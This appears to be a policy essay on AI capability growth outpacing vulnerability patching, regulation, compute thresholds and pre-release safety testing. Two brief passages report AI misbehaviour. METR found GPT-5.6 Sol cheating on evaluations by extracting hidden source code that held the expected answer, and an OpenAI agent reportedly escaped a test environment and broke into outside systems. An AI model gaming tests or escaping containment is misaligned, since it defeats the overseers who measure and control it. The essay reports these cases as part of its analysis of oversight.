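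The argument rests on frontier training becoming more expensive while any fixed capability becomes cheaper. A government can monitor the frontier by watching a few huge computing clusters, but to stop a particular dangerous capability from spreading, it has to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller machines. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

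Toner concludes that permanent restriction would be ineffective and oppressive, and that governments should use the time available to prepare. For cybersecurity, that could mean training the operators of power grids and water systems, building the best new models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biological threats, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens.

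Epoch AI has found that the window for general capability now averages four months, which is how far the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't recall them, and users can remove many of the safeguards.

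Four months may be too short an estimate. Epoch AI also found an average gap of eight points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At 14 points a year, eight points is about seven months of progress. The four-month lag and the eight-point gap probably don't match because the frontier moves in jumps. Makers of open-weight models may also tune them more heavily to benchmarks, in which case their real lag is longer. The lag in a specific skill, such as breaking into computers, can also be longer or shorter than the average over many tests.

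Efficiency shortens the window in two ways. The first is the access effect. Ignoring cheaper hardware, the time until a smaller budget can pay for a given capability is:

Years until affordable = log(first cost / available budget) / log(yearly efficiency factor)

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 2.8-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training budget can match the leader's current capability after about 27 months. If it falls tenfold a year, the follower needs 12 months. Training on the leader's outputs may shorten the wait further. If the follower then publishes its model's parameters, others can use the model without paying to train it.

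Efficiency also makes the published model cheaper to run. If the cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year, a job that takes $1,000 of computing when the capability first appears would take $100 after 12 to 17 months. The time to prepare therefore runs out in stages, as well-funded groups get the capability first and anyone with a good computer gets it later. In 2025 Toner thought that something that needed a world-class cluster could often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

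Toner suggests lengthening the window by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying wide release, but also admits that the time may still be too short. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or the necessary repairs might be too difficult. Several threats might also arrive together. If defenders needed a year for each five-point step and a step came every four months, they would be working on three at once.

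### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic deliberately opened an adaptation window on 7 April 2026. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, but decided not to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that selected organisations would get the model first and use it to repair their own systems.

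Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. According to Anthropic, it found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

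The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic was hurrying because many other companies would probably have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

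A May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that it was probably undercounting the patches. It also acknowledged that it was adding to the workload of overworked maintainers. Some had asked it to slow down.

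Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. The details remain secret until the disclosure period ends, but Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check the details against it.

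Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public count of the open-source flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records an early version of it. The counts below cover flaws of every severity, and the last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
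| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched a larger share of the reports as time went on, but the number of unpatched reports still tripled.

The security company VulnCheck takes a harsher view. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and more than 1,600 duplicates. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 217 are entries Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while maintainers have released patches for 629 reported flaws. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may account for some of the harshness.

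VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This may mean that few of the flaws are useful to attackers, which would make a large backlog matter less, but the number could also be low because defenders repaired flaws before attackers learned of them. It is therefore weak evidence about the danger. The quality of the findings is a better reason for doubt. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but they had checked only 17% of the total, and KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

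### When flaws accumulate faster than repairs

The two sets of counts are 164 days apart. In that time the number of reported flaws rose by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532, or about 149 reports and 23 patches a week. A simple formula then gives the size of the backlog:

Backlog after t weeks = starting backlog + (reports per week − patches per week) × t

The backlog grows whenever reports arrive faster than maintainers patch them. This table starts from the 4,458 unpatched reports of 2 November and is an illustration, not a forecast.

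| Assumption | Reports per week | Patches per week | Backlog after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates stay the same | 149 | 23 | 7,734 |
| Patching triples | 149 | 69 | 6,538 |
| Patching triples and reports halve | 75 | 69 | 4,614 |
| Patching rises tenfold | 149 | 230 | 2,352 |

Maintainers would have to patch about six and a half times as fast to keep the backlog from growing. If Anthropic stopped reporting, they would need almost four years to clear it at the old rate.

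The calculation overstates the problem by treating every report as a flaw that needs a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, and some of those will be false alarms or harmless bugs. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed many duplicates from the November totals, so the number of distinct reports may have grown faster than the table assumes.

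In another respect the calculation understates the problem, because flaws also wait to be reported to maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to pacing its reports to what maintainers can handle, which protects maintainers but leaves more flaws waiting. The counts also don't measure whether users have installed the patches, which protect nobody until they do.

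The average doesn't show how unevenly the work falls. radare2, a program for reverse engineering other software, has over a million lines of code and one main maintainer, who works on it as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes signing the project up for Anthropic's free scanning service and receiving 372 reports two weeks later. They were well written, and the maintainer found no false alarms among them. The project's policy is to fix and disclose any known flaw within 24 hours, but at one repair a day, fixing all 372 would take just over a year.

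The maintainer had already fixed everything that an OpenAI tool had found earlier in 2026. An older Claude model had also searched Firefox before Mythos Preview found ten times as many flaws there. A new generation of models can therefore give defenders a new backlog just after they have cleared the last one.

### The arXiv submission cap

The same imbalance has appeared in scientific publishing. arXiv hosts research papers before journals have reviewed them, and its moderators check that each submission is suitable. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it reported that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

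Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that October's total was higher still, at 42,152. But October has one more day than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with nearly 3% a month on the earlier trend. The cap may have slowed the growth, though one month is too little to tell. It cannot stop growth that comes from more people submitting one or two papers each. It also restricts a careful researcher with three good papers as much as someone who quickly generated three.

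In both software and publishing, AI made it easy to produce things that a person then has to check. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, responded much as arXiv did. Since 26 October it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. According to VulnCheck, the project had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being security flaws, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine.

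### Whether AI speeds up the repairs too

Defenders can also use these models. An AI that can find a flaw can often write the patch, and later it can check new code before release. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for both jobs. Toner thought that having defenders always use newer models than attackers would work to some extent in some cases.

Companies appear to patch flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 700 a week, roughly 30 times the open-source rate, even though Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos Preview. The flaws may have been easier to fix, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies being able to change their own code directly, while an open-source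 fix usually has to go through a volunteer and a formal disclosure process. Among the Glasswing partners, one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

AI therefore speeds up repair most where an organisation has paid staff and control of its own systems. Firefox is also open source, but more than 100 developers worked on Mozilla's repairs to it over about two months. A hobbyist with the same model still has to understand, test and take responsibility for each patch.

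Money could close part of that gap. In August 2026 Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, including automated patching, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). A person must approve each patch to guard against a model introducing new flaws, so the number of qualified people still limits how quickly flaws are fixed.

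Better reports might help as much as more computing. KIberblick runs its own AI search for flaws and checks each one, with reproducible evidence, before sending it to a maintainer. It says it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. The effort is tiny and KIberblick is describing its own work, but the result suggests maintainers can act quickly on a small number of well-checked reports.

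Attackers are getting faster as well. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) relays a warning from computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A patch in an open-source project is one such clue, because anyone can read the changed code and work out what was wrong with the old version. Software developers have traditionally kept flaws secret until a fix was ready and then given users weeks to install it. If an agent can build an attack within those weeks, users have to install each patch almost as soon as it appears.

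## Whether law and regulators can keep up

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the law that governs it, so that new rules arrive late or fit an older product. A software project can change its rules for flaw reports overnight. A legislature usually needs a year or more to put a new law into effect, while the best models now gain five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index about every four months.

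Legislating earlier is also difficult, for a reason the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can still steer it but doesn't know what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers named this the Collingridge dilemma. Late control is especially hard with open-weight models because a developer can't recall them after release.

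In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei restated both problems. Amodei wrote that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already suspected that future models might help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. It concluded that laws should, for the time being, make developers disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026 Amodei thought that Claude Mythos Preview had put the danger beyond doubt, and worried that governments' first responses were at least a year behind the technology.

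As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei is well informed but has a large stake in the answer. The company grew quickly in the years without binding rules, and it can afford compliance costs that might hold back a smaller rival. But he also asks in the essay for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, and that power would apply to Anthropic's models too.

Slow regulation can also delay benefits. A drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and Amodei expects AI to produce many more candidates than the agencies can handle. In medicine, he worries more that regulators will delay progress than that they will miss a serious risk.

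### How long four laws took

Four laws now place duties on the developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Main duties begin | Proposal to effect | Some models released in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months | ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro |
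| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Illinois SB 315 | By early 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | About a year | GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra |

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for a single model that could do many jobs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled" to change the Act to deal with generative models. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the resulting rules took effect. GPT-5 scored 37 points higher on the capabilities index than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

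California moved much faster, but at 14 points a year the best models still gain almost three steps in 12 months. SB 53 was also the state's second attempt, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The wait was 23 months if counted from the introduction of SB 1047.

Several of the start dates have moved or apply to only part of a law. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it, but a later agreement moved the date to January 2027. Illinois became the first state to require annual independent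 audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), but the audits do not start until 2028.

A long delay weakens some legal duties less than others. The California and New York laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, which is a plan for finding and limiting severe risks, and to report serious incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around this approach. Lawmakers can write such duties without knowing what the next model will do, but this leaves the developer to set most of the safety standard.

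### Compute thresholds and how efficiency weakens them

These laws use training compute to pick out the models that matter. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The US state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

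Compute is a practical test because a developer can calculate it before training begins, from the planned number of parameters and tokens, and a regulator can check the figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran. Among models built at the same time with similar methods, more compute usually means more capability. Improvements in efficiency make compute a less reliable guide to capability, as these estimates from Epoch AI show.

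| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in the estimate | ECI | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 141.8 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.1 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.6 | No | No |
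| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 149.7 | No | No |

About eight and a half months after GPT-5, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within 0.3 points of it with a little over a seventh of the compute. The 90% intervals for the two scores are nearly identical (146.9 to 156.9 and 147.3 to 156.3). On these figures, the EU presumes that GPT-5 poses a systemic risk but does not presume that DeepSeek V4 Pro does, even though it is about as capable and anyone can download its parameters.

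In the other rows, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within half a point of Grok 4 using less than a hundredth of the compute, so the two models fall on opposite sides of both lines. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored almost five points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet it is below the EU line and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is above it.

None of these figures is precise. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated training compute is only 3% below the EU threshold, well within the likely error, and any substantial further training would have put it over. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but it would have to be nearly seven times too high for the two models to have used equal compute. DeepSeek's models may also be less capable than their scores suggest if DeepSeek tunes them to benchmarks.

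The drift should continue as long as efficiency improves. At gains of 2.8- to 10-fold a year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 to 27 months.

### Why the same lines also catch more and more models

Growing training budgets cause the opposite problem. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The paper extrapolated the size of the largest training run, which had been growing 4.6-fold a year, and assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest much as they had been since 2010.

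These numbers could be much lower or higher. In a conservative scenario, where investment levels off after the current data centres are finished, about 10 models would be above the threshold by 2027 and 61 by 2030. In an aggressive scenario, there would be 80 and 528. All of these counts leave out obscure models and treat every version built on one pretraining run as a single model, so a regulator that had to examine each version would have many more cases.

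Lawmakers could adjust the threshold every year, but they would first have to decide its purpose. A threshold meant to single out the few leading developers has to rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to catch a particular dangerous capability has to fall as that capability takes less compute to reach. In the table, both start at 10²⁶ FLOP, then the first rises 4.6-fold a year and the second falls 2.8-fold a year.

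| Years later | Line that follows the largest runs | Line that follows a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |

After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 2,000, so no single threshold can serve both purposes. The lower one would also cover many harmless models.

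Both the EU and US states have some ways to adjust their rules. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new Act, and can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model as risky as those above it. California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, although the legislature still has to pass them. In the bill it passed in June 2025, New York's legislature tried to close one gap by also covering models that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

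### Testing capabilities, or regulating by revenue

A regulator could instead test what a model can do. President Trump chose this approach in his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told officials to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls such a benchmark a sturdier basis for reviewing models than the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 order.

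A capability test would treat GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro alike, but someone has to be able to run it reliably. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not trust any of these estimates. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied.

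Harder tests are expensive to build. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the testing company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which a model would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against governments such as Russia's and North Korea's. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose its value as a test once someone published it.

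The definition of a dangerous capability can also change over time. The Center for American Progress quotes the White House's August framework as covering models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" means the date the framework is applied, a model as capable as Mythos Preview will no longer be covered once the most advanced models are well ahead of it, even though it can still break into the same computers.

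The third option is to regulate the company. ArcaMax reports that the draft Great American AI Act would place its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California and New York use the same figure alongside their compute thresholds. Revenue is easy to audit, and a company can't escape the rule by training its models more efficiently. The rule can also cover models that the company is using internally before release.

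Revenue measures commercial success, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A small company that gives away a powerful open-weight model may earn little from it. A revenue test suits duties that need a large staff, such as writing detailed safety reports. A government that wants to catch every model with a dangerous capability still has to test models, and compute remains useful for deciding which ones to test first.

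### How much time evaluators get

Testing takes time that developers often don't give. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed, including these:

| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
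| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, says at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. None of these evaluators had that long. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) likewise reports that the longest continuous access to GPT-5 lasted between two and three weeks. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked the figures, and many developers disclose nothing, so the list can't prove that testing periods are shrinking. However, some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks.

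Evaluators who get a model shortly before its release may not have time to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that with more time, evaluators could design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again, which should reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. The developer would have to provide staff time and might have to release the model later. They add that more time would solve only part of the problem, because evaluators usually see only a model's outputs and often know little about how the developer trained it. The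 EU code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from questioning the model through an ordinary interface to full access to its parameters.

A government agency with enough staff might be able to test frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a mandatory pre-release test would be only as effective as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, allows. It counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released a major version every 67 days, as OpenAI did from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, CAISI would face about 27 evaluations a year. At four weeks each, about two would be under way at any time. If CAISI had to test every model, and each company released one every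 20 days, about seven would be under way. Either workload looks possible for a well-funded agency, so the greater difficulty may be getting companies to wait.

Evaluators currently have little power to make developers wait. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that testers have to stay on good terms with them. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on private information. METR said that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

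Testing models just before release can also be too late. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. It was using two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should therefore test models during training.

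### How the US government came to review GPT-5.6

The US government began reviewing GPT-5.6 before it had settled on a review procedure. An early draft of the June order would have asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The signed version asks for access up to 30 days before a developer plans to share the model with other trusted partners, which may be well before public release. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Officials had 60 days to work out the details.

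Events overtook that schedule before June ended. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline while disputing the order. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first of two cases within a month in which concern about capabilities kept a company's best model from general release.

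GPT-5.6 was the second. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

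Two days later OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies. It had expected to stagger the release, but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. OpenAI assessed Sol as below its "critical" level for hacking. Sol had found flaws and some components of an attack in the software behind two web browsers, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own.

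The White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The limited preview had lasted 13 days. Government can evidently act as fast as the industry when it relies on executive power and a company's cooperation. It is much harder to tell whether the review made anyone safer, because the government has published neither its tests nor their results.

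Roytburg and Nolan report complaints that this amounts to licensing without published criteria or a right of appeal. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told them it has "no consistent rules". An official could favour one company over another, and the other would have no legal remedy. The administration defends the process as voluntary, but that is less convincing after what happened to Anthropic.

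Secrecy has continued. Forlini (2026) reported that on 4 August the White House showed its draft framework to selected companies and said it had no plans to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the final version still unpublished on 10 September. On 13 October, Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions* reported that it was still unpublished and that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could prevent the UK AI Security Institute from testing models before release.

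There is a case for keeping the benchmark secret, since developers could train models to do well on a published test and attackers could learn from it. Those risks don't explain withholding the deadlines, the grounds for a delay or the list of people who decide.

GPT-6 Astra was a harder test of the arrangement in September. It was the first model OpenAI placed at its critical level, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests, then gave the model to a limited group of organisations a few days before its paying customers got it. This gave those organisations only days to prepare, but hospitals and water companies need far longer to replace old systems.

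### Federal bills pending in December 2026

Congress has moved faster than usual on AI, but it has passed nothing. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. About seven weeks later, the two representatives introduced the draft's core as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

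*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) identifies three leading proposals as of early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
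| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of any advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm that models do to third parties |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the way regulators treat new drugs, and it depends most on how quickly the regulator can work. If approval took 60 days, a developer on OpenAI's recent schedule would have its next version almost ready when the last one was cleared. The SAFE AI Act would address the problem Hobbhahn raised, because evaluators inside a company could see a model before release. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the best models improved by 14 points a year, they would gain 21 points in that time, close to the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

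Liability stays useful longer than a list of technical requirements because a court can apply it to a model nobody had imagined when the law passed. But it applies only after harm has occurred. The Institute for Security and Technology calls liability the hardest part of a regulatory system to define, and thinks the other duties would lack consequences without a workable standard for severe harm.

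If Congress has not passed a bill when its term ends in early January, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Even a popular proposal from December 2026 is therefore unlikely to bind anyone before late 2027.

### Whether waiting for evidence produces better rules

Developers' own safety policies provide some of the best evidence for waiting to legislate. Amodei writes that when Anthropic commits itself to a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. Anthropic can rewrite its policy when that happens, but changing a law is much harder. Similarly, if the EU had passed its 2021 proposal within a year, the law would have had no rules for models like GPT-4.

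The argument's weakness is the delay between seeing the evidence and having a law. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, or perhaps seven. California's 12 months is the shortest clear interval among the four laws. If a legislature started work on the day a dangerous capability first appeared and moved as fast as California, its law would take effect five to eight months after people could download a model with a similar capability.

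Waiting for evidence is a workable policy only if somebody already has the authority to act on it. Amodei's current proposal would create that authority. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. The threshold would still miss a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro unless regulators set it low and updated it.

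Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make a related argument for leaving the details open. In a press release on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom rejects "freezing" perfect rules in place and prefers competing private verifiers whom the government holds accountable for results. This could keep tests current, but it could also lead developers to choose the most lenient verifier, so a government would have to inspect the verifiers and be ready to disqualify some.

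The events of 2026 support part of each position. The White House issued its order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with a much clearer idea of the threat than anyone had in 2023. But officials had to improvise with export controls and private requests because Congress had not decided who could delay a model, on what evidence, or how a company could appeal. Lawmakers could have settled those questions years earlier without knowing about Mythos. They therefore have good reason to wait before setting technical tests and thresholds, but little reason to delay legal powers and disclosure duties, which also help produce the evidence they would be waiting for.

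Waiting for conclusive evidence before regulating is hardest to justify for biological weapons. Amodei expects them to be much harder to manage than hacking, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far worse. The first such evidence might be an attack that kills a great many people, so lawmakers would have to act on test results and forecasts instead.

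## The case for slowing the pace, and the case against

If laws, repairs and safety tests can't keep up with new models, one remedy is to slow their development. Some people think frequent small releases already give society the best chance to adjust. Others want to pause development, and in 2026 the heads of several leading developers said it should continue more slowly.

### Adjusting through small releases

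OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the case for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which came out in February 2023, a few weeks before GPT-4. In outline, the argument is:

1. People and institutions learn what AI does mainly by using it, and laboratory tests can't replace that experience.
2. Small steps lead to small mistakes, which developers and governments can correct before the next step.
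3. If developers hold models back while progress continues, the eventual release will be a bigger shock.

Developers should therefore release each improvement while it is still small.

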